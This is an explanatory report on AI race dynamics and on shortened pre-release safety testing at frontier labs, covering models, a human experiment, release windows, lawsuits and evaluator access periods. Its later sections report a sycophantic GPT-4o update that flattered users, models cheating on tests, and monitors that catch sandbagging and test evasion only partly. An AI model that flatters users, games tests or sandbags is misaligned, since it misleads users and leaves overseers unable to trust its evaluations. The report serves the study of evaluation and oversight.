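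In the model, the distance to the prize can by itself change which behaviour wins. At a disaster probability of 0.6, unsafe teams take over when the prize is near, and safe behaviour wins when it is far away. Real developers can respond only to how far away they believe the prize is. If the model is right, an industry could therefore become careless just because it came to believe AGI was near, even if the technology and its dangers hadn't changed. This is the clearest theoretical support for the worry that expecting AGI soon weakens safety.

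Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out customers and the public. If a disaster also hurt outsiders, society would want safety at much lower values of p, but the developers' incentives would stay the same, so the dilemma zone would be wider than the paper's figures imply. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the rival team. The thresholds for a near prize didn't change, because a safe team that is losing the race has very little payoff left to lose.

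Measuring payoffs per round also gives speed a lot of weight. A prize that arrives in two thirds of the time counts as worth 50% more, which is why the developers should jointly accept up to a one-in-three chance of disaster. Without that bonus, they would be better off being safe at any risk above zero. The thresholds also apply to what *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a later paper that uses the same model, calls well-mixed populations, where any team may end up racing any other, whereas the leading AI companies face the same few rivals year after year.

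Safety testing also takes up much less of a development cycle than s = 1.5 implies. If a company could skip four weeks of testing in a 26-week cycle, s would be about 1.18 and the dilemma zone would run from 0.15 to 0.72, which is wider than before even though the company gains less speed. Even if s were barely above 1, the zone would run from almost zero to 0.67. In this model a tiny lead wins the entire prize, so a company would take a serious risk to finish a day earlier.

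### How people behave in such a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested this kind of race on people. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

Each member of a pair played a company in a technology race. In each round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%,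 60% or 90% depending on the group.

People chose the unsafe option in 64.0% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan that people facing 90% would choose the unsafe option less often than those facing 60%. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group chose the unsafe option significantly more often than the others, but the researchers added that group after seeing how people had behaved in the first two.

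The rules of the game may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. When half a step decides who takes the prize, an occasional unsafe choice can raise a player's expected score at almost any maximum. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under the rules, and one player always chooses safely. If the other makes a single unsafe choice, she finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, her risk of a setback is only 10%, because just one of her nine choices was unsafe. Her expected score is about 99 points, compared with 59 if she had stayed safe and tied.

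Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The strongest was that the odds of a player being unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had been unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea that careless behaviour spreads between competitors. But the link was weaker in the statistical model they had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

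The experiment gives some support to the claim that people match a careless rival, but not much to the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes them careless. When both players had just been safe, players who were behind were more likely to be unsafe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and in only one version of the main analysis. In the simpler versions, which average over all situations, players who were ahead were if anything slightly less safe.

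It also can't show that competition made anyone less safe, because every participant had a rival. Older experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, come closer to testing this. They often find that people take more risks when the winner gets a larger share of the reward or when their chance of winning is low, though the effect varies with the rules and with how people did in earlier contests.

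The game differs from an AI company's situation in more than the size of the stakes. After every round, players saw whether their rival had been safe and how much risk it had built up. OpenAI can see when Anthropic launches a model but usually not how much testing Anthropic skipped, so it may respond to a mistaken belief that Anthropic was careless, or fail to notice when it was. Players' choices also couldn't harm anyone outside the game, and players had no colleagues, board or regulator to object.

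### Choosing a release window

A company with a dangerous model can release it to some people before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a single lab whose new model is good at finding flaws in software. The lab can release the model to everyone, give it to defenders first and to the public some weeks later, or keep it from both.

Releasing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to everyone at once would help attackers more than defenders. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues estimated how often each step would succeed in a week with Mythos Preview. Their figures imply that an attacker would be ready after about seven weeks on average, while a defender would take about ten to ship a patch. If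 attackers had only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they would need almost twelve weeks, so the patch would usually come first.

In the model, the lab weighs this protection against a fixed cost for each week it keeps the new model from the public. The best head start for Mythos was 24 weeks when defenders had two flaws to deal with and 12 weeks when they had one. With two flaws, the head start lowered attack frequency to 0.27, from 0.34 under a full public release.

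In this analysis, pressure to deploy increases what a lab loses each week it waits. As that loss grows, the best window gets shorter, and eventually the lab does better by releasing the model to everyone at once. A lab with impatient investors or servers standing ready would give defenders less time even if it cared just as much about their safety.

The 168-day head start is an illustration, not a recommendation. Landolt and colleagues had no public figure for the cost of delay, so they picked one from the range in which the best answer lies between no delay and a total embargo. For the models' abilities, they used estimates that GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while playing a panel of five security experts. The finding that defenders should get a head start is more robust than its exact length. A head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the panel's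 estimates.

The paper leaves rivalry between labs for future work, but such competition could change the answer a great deal. If a rival released an equally capable model to everyone in week eight of a 24-week head start, attackers could use that model, and the remaining sixteen weeks would protect nobody. Leads in general ability now typically last about seven weeks, so a lab acting alone probably couldn't count on a head start that long. The paper's model also treats the new system's abilities as known from the start, whereas a real company learns about them through evaluation, which takes time.

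### Does the winner take all?

The race models leave out the lawsuits and lost customers that a careless company faces in ordinary business. A bank choosing an AI model to handle its accounts may also pay more for one with a good safety record.

Such forces also reward a careless company's more careful rivals, which Han and colleagues' model leaves out. In the model, when an unsafe team wins and then suffers a disaster, the prize disappears and the safe team gets nothing. If the safe team could carry on and collect the prize, it would expect pB/W against an unsafe rival instead of almost nothing. With s = 1.5, safety would then risk-dominate from a disaster probability of 0.54 upwards, rather than 0.78, and more than half of the dilemma zone would disappear.

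This works only if people notice the failure and enough of the market survives for a competitor to serve. It fits a chatbot that leaks customers' data much better than a catastrophe that ruins the careful company too. Customers must also recognise safety. They notice at once when a model refuses a legitimate request, but they can't see whether its developer spent three weeks or three days looking for dangerous abilities. Reputation may therefore protect the safety measures customers can see but do little for evaluations before release.

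*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate, four of which match the four boxes of the payoff table above. Cooperation is easier when companies do well if all are careful (shared upside), do badly if all are careless (shared downside), lose little by being careful alone (low exposure) and gain little by being careless alone (low advantage). The fifth is high trust, which matters most near the top of the dilemma zone, where doubt about the rival is the only reason to be unsafe.

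Exposure and advantage are largest when the winner takes the whole prize, and both would shrink if the slower team kept some of it. With s = 1.5, giving the slower team a quarter of the prize would lower the upper threshold from 0.78 to 0.60, and giving it two fifths would lower the threshold to about 0.45. With an equal split, the upper threshold would fall to the joint threshold of 0.33, and the dilemma would disappear. Speed would still have some value, but it would no longer make the teams' interests conflict.

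Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also warn against focusing on relative gains when absolute gains matter more, and against overestimating how much developers' interests conflict. Such mistakes can do harm, because a company that wrongly thinks second place is worthless will behave as the race models predict.

The lead in model quality has changed hands often, which is evidence that the market has not been winner-takes-all so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each lost the lead and kept selling their models. In Han and colleagues' terms, a single release has been worth something like b, the income from one round, and nobody has yet collected B, the prize for winning the race. A company that sees its next model this way has little reason to take a large risk to launch it a week earlier.

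But the same changes of lead make Armstrong and colleagues' model more worrying. Companies that keep overtaking one another must be close in capability, and they can see that they are. In the model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a lower level of safety if the gap is small. This result still requires a prize that only one team can win, so it applies to AI companies only if AGI would be such a prize.

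Past launches can't show whether AGI would give its owner a lasting lead. If AGI let its owner automate AI research and pull steadily further ahead, rivals would not retake the lead as they have before, and a company could reasonably treat years of shared success as irrelevant. If rivals could copy AGI within months, as they have copied earlier advances, the lead could keep changing hands. People who expect AGI soon disagree about which would happen, and the date they expect tells us little about their view. Believing that AGI is near is therefore not enough to produce the race in these models. A company also has to believe that coming second would be much worse than coming first.

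Even a company that believes both may have no reason to hurry a public release. In all the race models, the prize goes to the team that finishes development first, and a company can use a new AI model for its own research while outside testers are still examining it. Shortening pre-release tests would help it win only if the release brought in something the research needed, such as revenue, investment or user data. The race models apply more directly to precautions during training and internal use, where skipping a step speeds up development of the next AI model.

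## What is cut from safety testing when the launch date comes first

Companies sometimes shorten their tests before a release, whether or not this helps them win a race. When training overruns and the launch date stays the same, the safety team must leave out some tests. The company is then likely to miss faults that the omitted tests would have found.

### What testers leave out

The slowest tests are the obvious ones to drop. A computer can run thousands of single-question tests on a model overnight, while people may need weeks to hold long conversations with it or invent new attacks. A team that keeps only the quick tests can miss faults that appear after many messages.

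The *First Amended Complaint* (2025) filed by Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over the death of their son, compares two of GPT-4o's scores for handling requests for self-harm instructions. The model, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 100% when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several rounds. The later questions may also have been harder, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop. Extra days of testing before the release would have helped only if OpenAI had spent them on long conversations.

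Testers can save time by starting on an earlier checkpoint. But the last stage of training often changes which requests a model refuses and how it talks to people, so some results may be out of date by launch. The team can repeat a few tests on the final version. If the scores match, the other results probably still hold, but the team would still miss a new fault in an area it didn't retest.

A team may also keep every test but put less effort into each one. A model that fails a hacking task may succeed with better instructions, more tools or more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

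P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, testers have an 18% chance of seeing a success in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. A team that stopped at ten would probably report that the model can't do the task, but an attacker who kept trying would find that it can. The length of each attempt matters too. Astra's first working browser attack came after 29 hours, so OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had stopped the attempt at 24.

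External evaluators have particular trouble finding rare behaviour in a short time. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand, testers who check 300 conversations have a 26% chance of seeing it, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. In 2026, for example, Apollo had three days with Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute couldn't complete its tests of whether the model can evade monitoring. OpenAI had already delayed parts of that release, though, so a fixed launch date may not have been the reason.

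Even a full set of tests is of limited use if it ends the day before launch. A company can add a filter or rewrite a model's system prompt within hours, but retraining takes longer and produces a new version of the model, which needs its own tests. If testers find a serious problem that late, the company has to delay the launch, hold back a feature, release an older version or rely on a quick patch.

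Companies can also put off writing up the results until after launch. When a system card is late, people start using the model before outsiders can check which tests the company ran, though the delay doesn't make the model itself more dangerous.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous sources, that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one of the sources complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

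A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He thought this was enough time to complete them but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". Expecting this, the team had held practice runs for a few weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model arrived.

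In April the representative and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had also agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This makes the party invitations look less reckless, because OpenAI could have held the party for the earlier version. But the plan could work only if a week of testing was enough to reveal a problem and someone had time to recognise it. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

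OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said OpenAI had initially held back some audio and visual features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future. Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers "just days" with its latest models, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

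Many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the company treated its new safety process as an afterthought. They were concerned about the precedent as much as about this model. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. It rated GPT-4o low-risk in three of the framework's four categories and medium in the fourth, persuasion. Those ratings are somewhat reassuring, but until the card was published the public had only the company's word for them.

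GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a launch date squeezing safety tests, because an OpenAI representative confirmed it. It is much weaker evidence that expectations of AGI affect launch dates, since none of the people quoted by the Post said leaders chose the date because they thought AGI was near. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests commercial motives.

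### The update OpenAI withdrew

A company can also miss a fault because it has no test for it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

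The update combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, had in-house experts talk to it, checked its safety (mainly for misuse by malicious users) and tried it on a small number of customers. The automated results generally looked good, and the customers seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this vague doubt against the favourable results and decided to launch.

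The customer trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured, among other things, how often people clicked thumbs-up, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn those clicks. A model that had learned to please people too much would tend to do well.

OpenAI could see something was wrong by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

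Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes these events as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely. That is fair if it means the company didn't yet understand the model it launched. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline, a rival or AGI, so this was at most ordinary haste to release a product, and a poor choice of tests explains it at least as well. Another month of the same automated tests would probably have produced the same good scores, though more time might have let the experts work out what was bothering them.

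OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the numbers looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, and the GPT-5 system card that August included some. But OpenAI was still tempted to rely on user ratings, and during the code red in December, Altman again urged staff to make better use of them.

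### Late and missing system cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. But paying subscribers could use the model from the start, so this was still a public release. Critics also said the first card lacked detail and included little about dangerous abilities.

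xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but it didn't publish a card until 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Meanwhile, users had noticed within days that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI acknowledged the problem and changed the model's instructions. A few hours of questions about politics might have revealed it earlier, but without a card, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone at xAI had asked them.

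A late model card can mean that the company hadn't finished testing the model before launch, or that it had finished but hadn't written up the results. Only in the first case would the company have released a model without knowing how safe it was. Readers could tell which had happened if the card gave the date of each test and the checkpoint used.

OpenAI published no separate card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. Testing a modest update less than a major new model can be sensible, but CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, saw less of a difference between the two. Its researchers got better results from GPT-4.1 after spending four to five hours writing new instructions for it from scratch. Less technical customers were far more likely to reuse their instructions from the older model,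 which would expose them to any new weaknesses.

Laws in California and the European Union have since begun to require some of this disclosure. Astra's card came out on launch day in September 2026.

Grok 4's launch came closest to AGI rhetoric, since Musk told viewers that the model was better than PhD level in every academic subject. But no public evidence shows that expecting AGI led xAI to launch without a model card. Google and OpenAI attributed their own omissions to how they classified the models, which has no obvious connection with AGI.

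### Lawsuits over compressed testing

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether the company had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market "to try to win the AI race".

The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch from later in the year to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. It alleges that OpenAI then cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The Raines are also suing up to ten investors, whom they can't yet name, for allegedly pressing OpenAI to launch sooner. The complaint attributes the early launch to a race for market dominance, not to AGI.

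The Post's reporting supports the claim about the week of testing, and the complaint cites press reports for it. But the Post didn't report that OpenAI had planned a later launch or cancelled months of tests, or that Altman had refused a request for more time. The representative it interviewed said the preparedness team had the full support of top executives. The complaint follows its account of the launch with a quotation from William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, about safety work rushed to meet a shipping date. Saunders had left in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, so the quotation can't be a firsthand account of that launch.

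OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The hurried week of testing may matter less to this case than it seems to, because the tests the Post described were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model could pass all of them and still talk dangerously to a suicidal teenager. The scores for long conversations are more relevant. The sycophantic update isn't directly relevant, since OpenAI released it two weeks after Adam died.

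OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from product liability law. Under strict product liability, families have to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If OpenAI wins that argument, the families would have to rely more on negligence, and evidence of hurried testing would become more important.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, and a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). Not all the families can rely on what happened in one week of May 2024, because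 the Lebanese family's case concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, almost two years after GPT-4o's launch.

Florida also sued OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, and in September asked for an injunction to halt the company's technology development. In nearly the same words as the Raines' suit, Florida's alleges that safety staff "demanded additional time" and "Altman personally overruled them", as quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that they share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The growing number of lawsuits therefore adds little independent evidence that OpenAI cut its testing short.

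The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. They also allege that it moved from one release to the next without enough testing, despite warnings from its employees. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, citing the Hugging Face attack. The attack happened during an evaluation, so a longer evaluation period would not by itself have prevented it. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to parental controls and other protections, according to The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. His statement, as reported, didn't address how long the company tests its models.

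Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states' demands extend beyond chatbots and would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. These demands are the part of the litigation most closely connected with AGI, and they concern future systems rather than the reasons for any past launch date.

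The lawsuits could still produce better evidence, because courts can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents. The documents might show the launch date OpenAI had planned for GPT-4o before it became concerned about Google's event, and how much testing it had scheduled.

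## Have safety evaluation periods become shorter?

Outsiders have to rely on unnamed insiders, system cards and external evaluators' reports to work out how long companies test their models, unless courts release OpenAI's internal schedules. The insiders say testing periods have fallen from months to days. Published dates support only part of that account, and they don't show how much work the testers did each day or which dangers they looked for.

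### The Financial Times investigation

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut the time for safety testing. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) summarizes the report, which relied on eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside. They said they now had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 and found its concerning abilities only after two months. The sources said testers had less than a week for o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. One o3 tester said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

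The complaints also concerned which models OpenAI tested. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse, such as developing biological weapons, by fine-tuning a model (training it further on specialist data) to see how dangerous it could become. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper found that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the versions it released.

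OpenAI answered that automated tests had made it more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no common standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Outsiders had little way to check this. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, pointed out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

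Other outlets repeated the finding, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they relied on the same eight people. METR's evaluation of o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI released on 16 April, provides a partial check. It spanned 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card. That is more than twice the newspaper's "under a week", though other testers may well have had less time than METR.

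The most precise public figure for o3's testing time is longer than the one in the newspaper, but METR still described its evaluation as having taken "a relatively short time", according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR had tried the model only with simple scaffolds (programs that give a model tools and keep it working on a task) and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

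### How long external evaluators have had

The most detailed public list of access periods is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the original documents are more reliable. The list stops in April 2026 and includes only models for which someone published a duration, so it can't show what is typical.

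The table below combines miclchen's list with OpenAI's system cards, METR's reports and Apollo's statements about Astra. A dash marks information missing from these sources.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Length of access or testing | First access before release | Version tested | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Six months (Financial Times) | Recruitment began about 7 months before | – | – |
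| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | – | February 2024 checkpoint | Could only send prompts and read answers |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside testers | Early March to late June | About 10 weeks | Several snapshots | – |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 9 days | – | – |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | About a week | Earlier checkpoint | – |
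| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | – | Earlier checkpoints | Simple scaffolds only; some of OpenAI's own results |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 28 days | – | Could read the model's reasoning in some tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Under a week | 7 days | Early snapshot | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 15 days | Two checkpoints | Possible bug in the final checkpoint |
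| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 11 days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo | – | 12 days | Two checkpoints | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | – | Two pre-release checkpoints | Biology filters switched off |
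| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | – | – | Final checkpoint, and a version without safeguards | Could read the model's raw reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | – | Near-final | Could read the model's reasoning for 2 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |

The figures in this table aren't comparable enough to show a trend. Those for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover periods in which many people joined and left, while METR's describe one team's work on one model. Reported lengths can differ even for the same evaluation, since OpenAI gives 15 days for METR's evaluation of o3 and METR gives three weeks. The data are also least complete for 2026, the year most needed to support a claim about current practice.

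Whether OpenAI appears to have rushed its testing of GPT-4o depends on which tests one counts. Outside testers had access to various snapshots of the model for about ten weeks before its launch, while OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks took one week.

GPT-4 is a weak baseline for similar reasons. It is a single case, and the system card that miclchen quotes gives the month OpenAI began recruiting experts, August 2022, but not how long any of them had the model. OpenAI asked them to "qualitatively probe, adversarially test, and generally provide feedback", which is broader than looking for dangerous abilities and would also have helped improve the product. The newspaper is therefore comparing the six-month length of a whole programme with the days that individual testers had with o3.

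A stronger reason to worry about short testing periods is that GPT-4's testers needed two months to find its concerning abilities. If such abilities in o3 had taken as long to find, a week of testing would have missed them. But people exploring an unfamiliar kind of model by hand probably need longer than people who already have tests from previous models, and nobody has published enough about the GPT-4 work to show how much of the two months its testers spent learning what to look for.

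Comparing one evaluator's work for one company avoids some of these problems. METR had 6 days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, 7 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at least 15 with o3 that spring and three weeks with GPT-5 in the summer. Its time with OpenAI's models was growing during the same months when the Financial Times reported that testers' time had shrunk. It then had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a more modest update. The UK AI Security Institute had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Three models in little over four months are too few to show a trend, although three working days is very short.

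None of these periods is long. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider one to three weeks short. In that time, they argue, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with existing tests, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Their benchmark is 20 business days, the period given in an EU code of practice as appropriate for most evaluations. METR first received GPT-5 20 business days before its release and spent three weeks on the evaluation. Every later model with a known starting date had a much shorter period.

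Days of access also exaggerate the time available for useful work. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, shows how this happens:

- On 4 November 2025 METR received an early checkpoint, and on 7 November another one.
- On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
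- On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report.

METR describes this as a two-week evaluation. But apart from results it labels as coming from an early checkpoint, everything in the published report dates from after the bug warning, which came two days before the draft and a week before the release. Software bugs can occur even when a company isn't rushing, but losing eight days would have mattered less in a thirty-day evaluation.

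Testers' complaints continued into 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published that July, reports that some testers had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios doesn't identify these testers or say which models they meant, so their account can't fill gaps in the table. Apollo had three days with Astra less than two months later, which would fit that account.

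In the published cases since September 2024, each evaluator's work on a model lasted between three days and about three weeks, which is shorter than the standard of 20 business days. It is uncertain whether these periods are shorter than in 2023, because GPT-4 is the only case from that year with a figure. Even less is known publicly about how long companies' own testing lasts.

### How much work fits into a day

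OpenAI's main answer to the Financial Times was automation, and some arithmetic shows how much that can achieve. Suppose a set of tests contains N tasks, the model attempts each of them k times, an attempt lasts h hours, and m attempts can run at once. The whole set then takes

T = Nkh/m

hours. With enough servers, a company can make m very large and finish in an evening what would otherwise take weeks.

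OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation that used more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and found about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour with Astra. People couldn't read that many attempts in any realistic evaluation period.

External evaluators have also automated part of their work. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that an AI system that read GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model probably wasn't hiding its abilities. The system read 789 runs, according to OpenAI's system card. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a similar monitor searched 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. Staff read those 27 and confirmed 14 cases. The monitor had caught 95% of the known examples in a collection of earlier cheating by other models, so METR lost little accuracy by not reading the other 358 runs.

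A monitor of this kind was less reliable at finding sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It caught 79% of artificial examples, and all seven runs it flagged in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were false alarms. Evaluators can therefore leave most of the reading to monitors for some faults, but people still need to judge the doubtful cases, and buying more servers doesn't speed up that work.

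The reply also assumes that h stays the same, but the tests have been getting longer. A test can measure a model's limit only if the model sometimes fails it. METR estimates that the software tasks a model completes half the time grew from about an hour and a half of human working time for o3 to two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. As that figure rises, evaluators have to replace short tasks with long ones. This raises h, though not in step with human working time, because a model may finish a task much faster than a person would. In one of the tests that OpenAI used for GPT-5, the model gets 24 hours to solve a data-science problem, and up to 100 hours in some experiments, while Apollo's whole period with Astra lasted 72 hours.

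Stopping an evaluation early can underestimate what a model can do, as a test of GPT-5.5 suggests. The UK AI Security Institute ran the model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving as attempts approached that limit. A higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

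The number of simultaneous attempts matters just as much, and external evaluators often can't choose it. According to Axios, they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can send through it. For example, a hypothetical test of 100 tasks with five attempts each, run 50 attempts at a time, takes 10 hours if each attempt lasts an hour. If each attempt lasts 20 hours, the test takes more than eight days, and if the developer also allows only 10 attempts at a time, it takes almost six weeks. Automation can therefore speed up OpenAI's internal tests without doing much for external evaluators.

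New tests are expensive to write as well as to run. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten tasks would cost up to $1 million before any model attempted them. One AI company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper for the evaluator but would mean testing the model on other people's systems.

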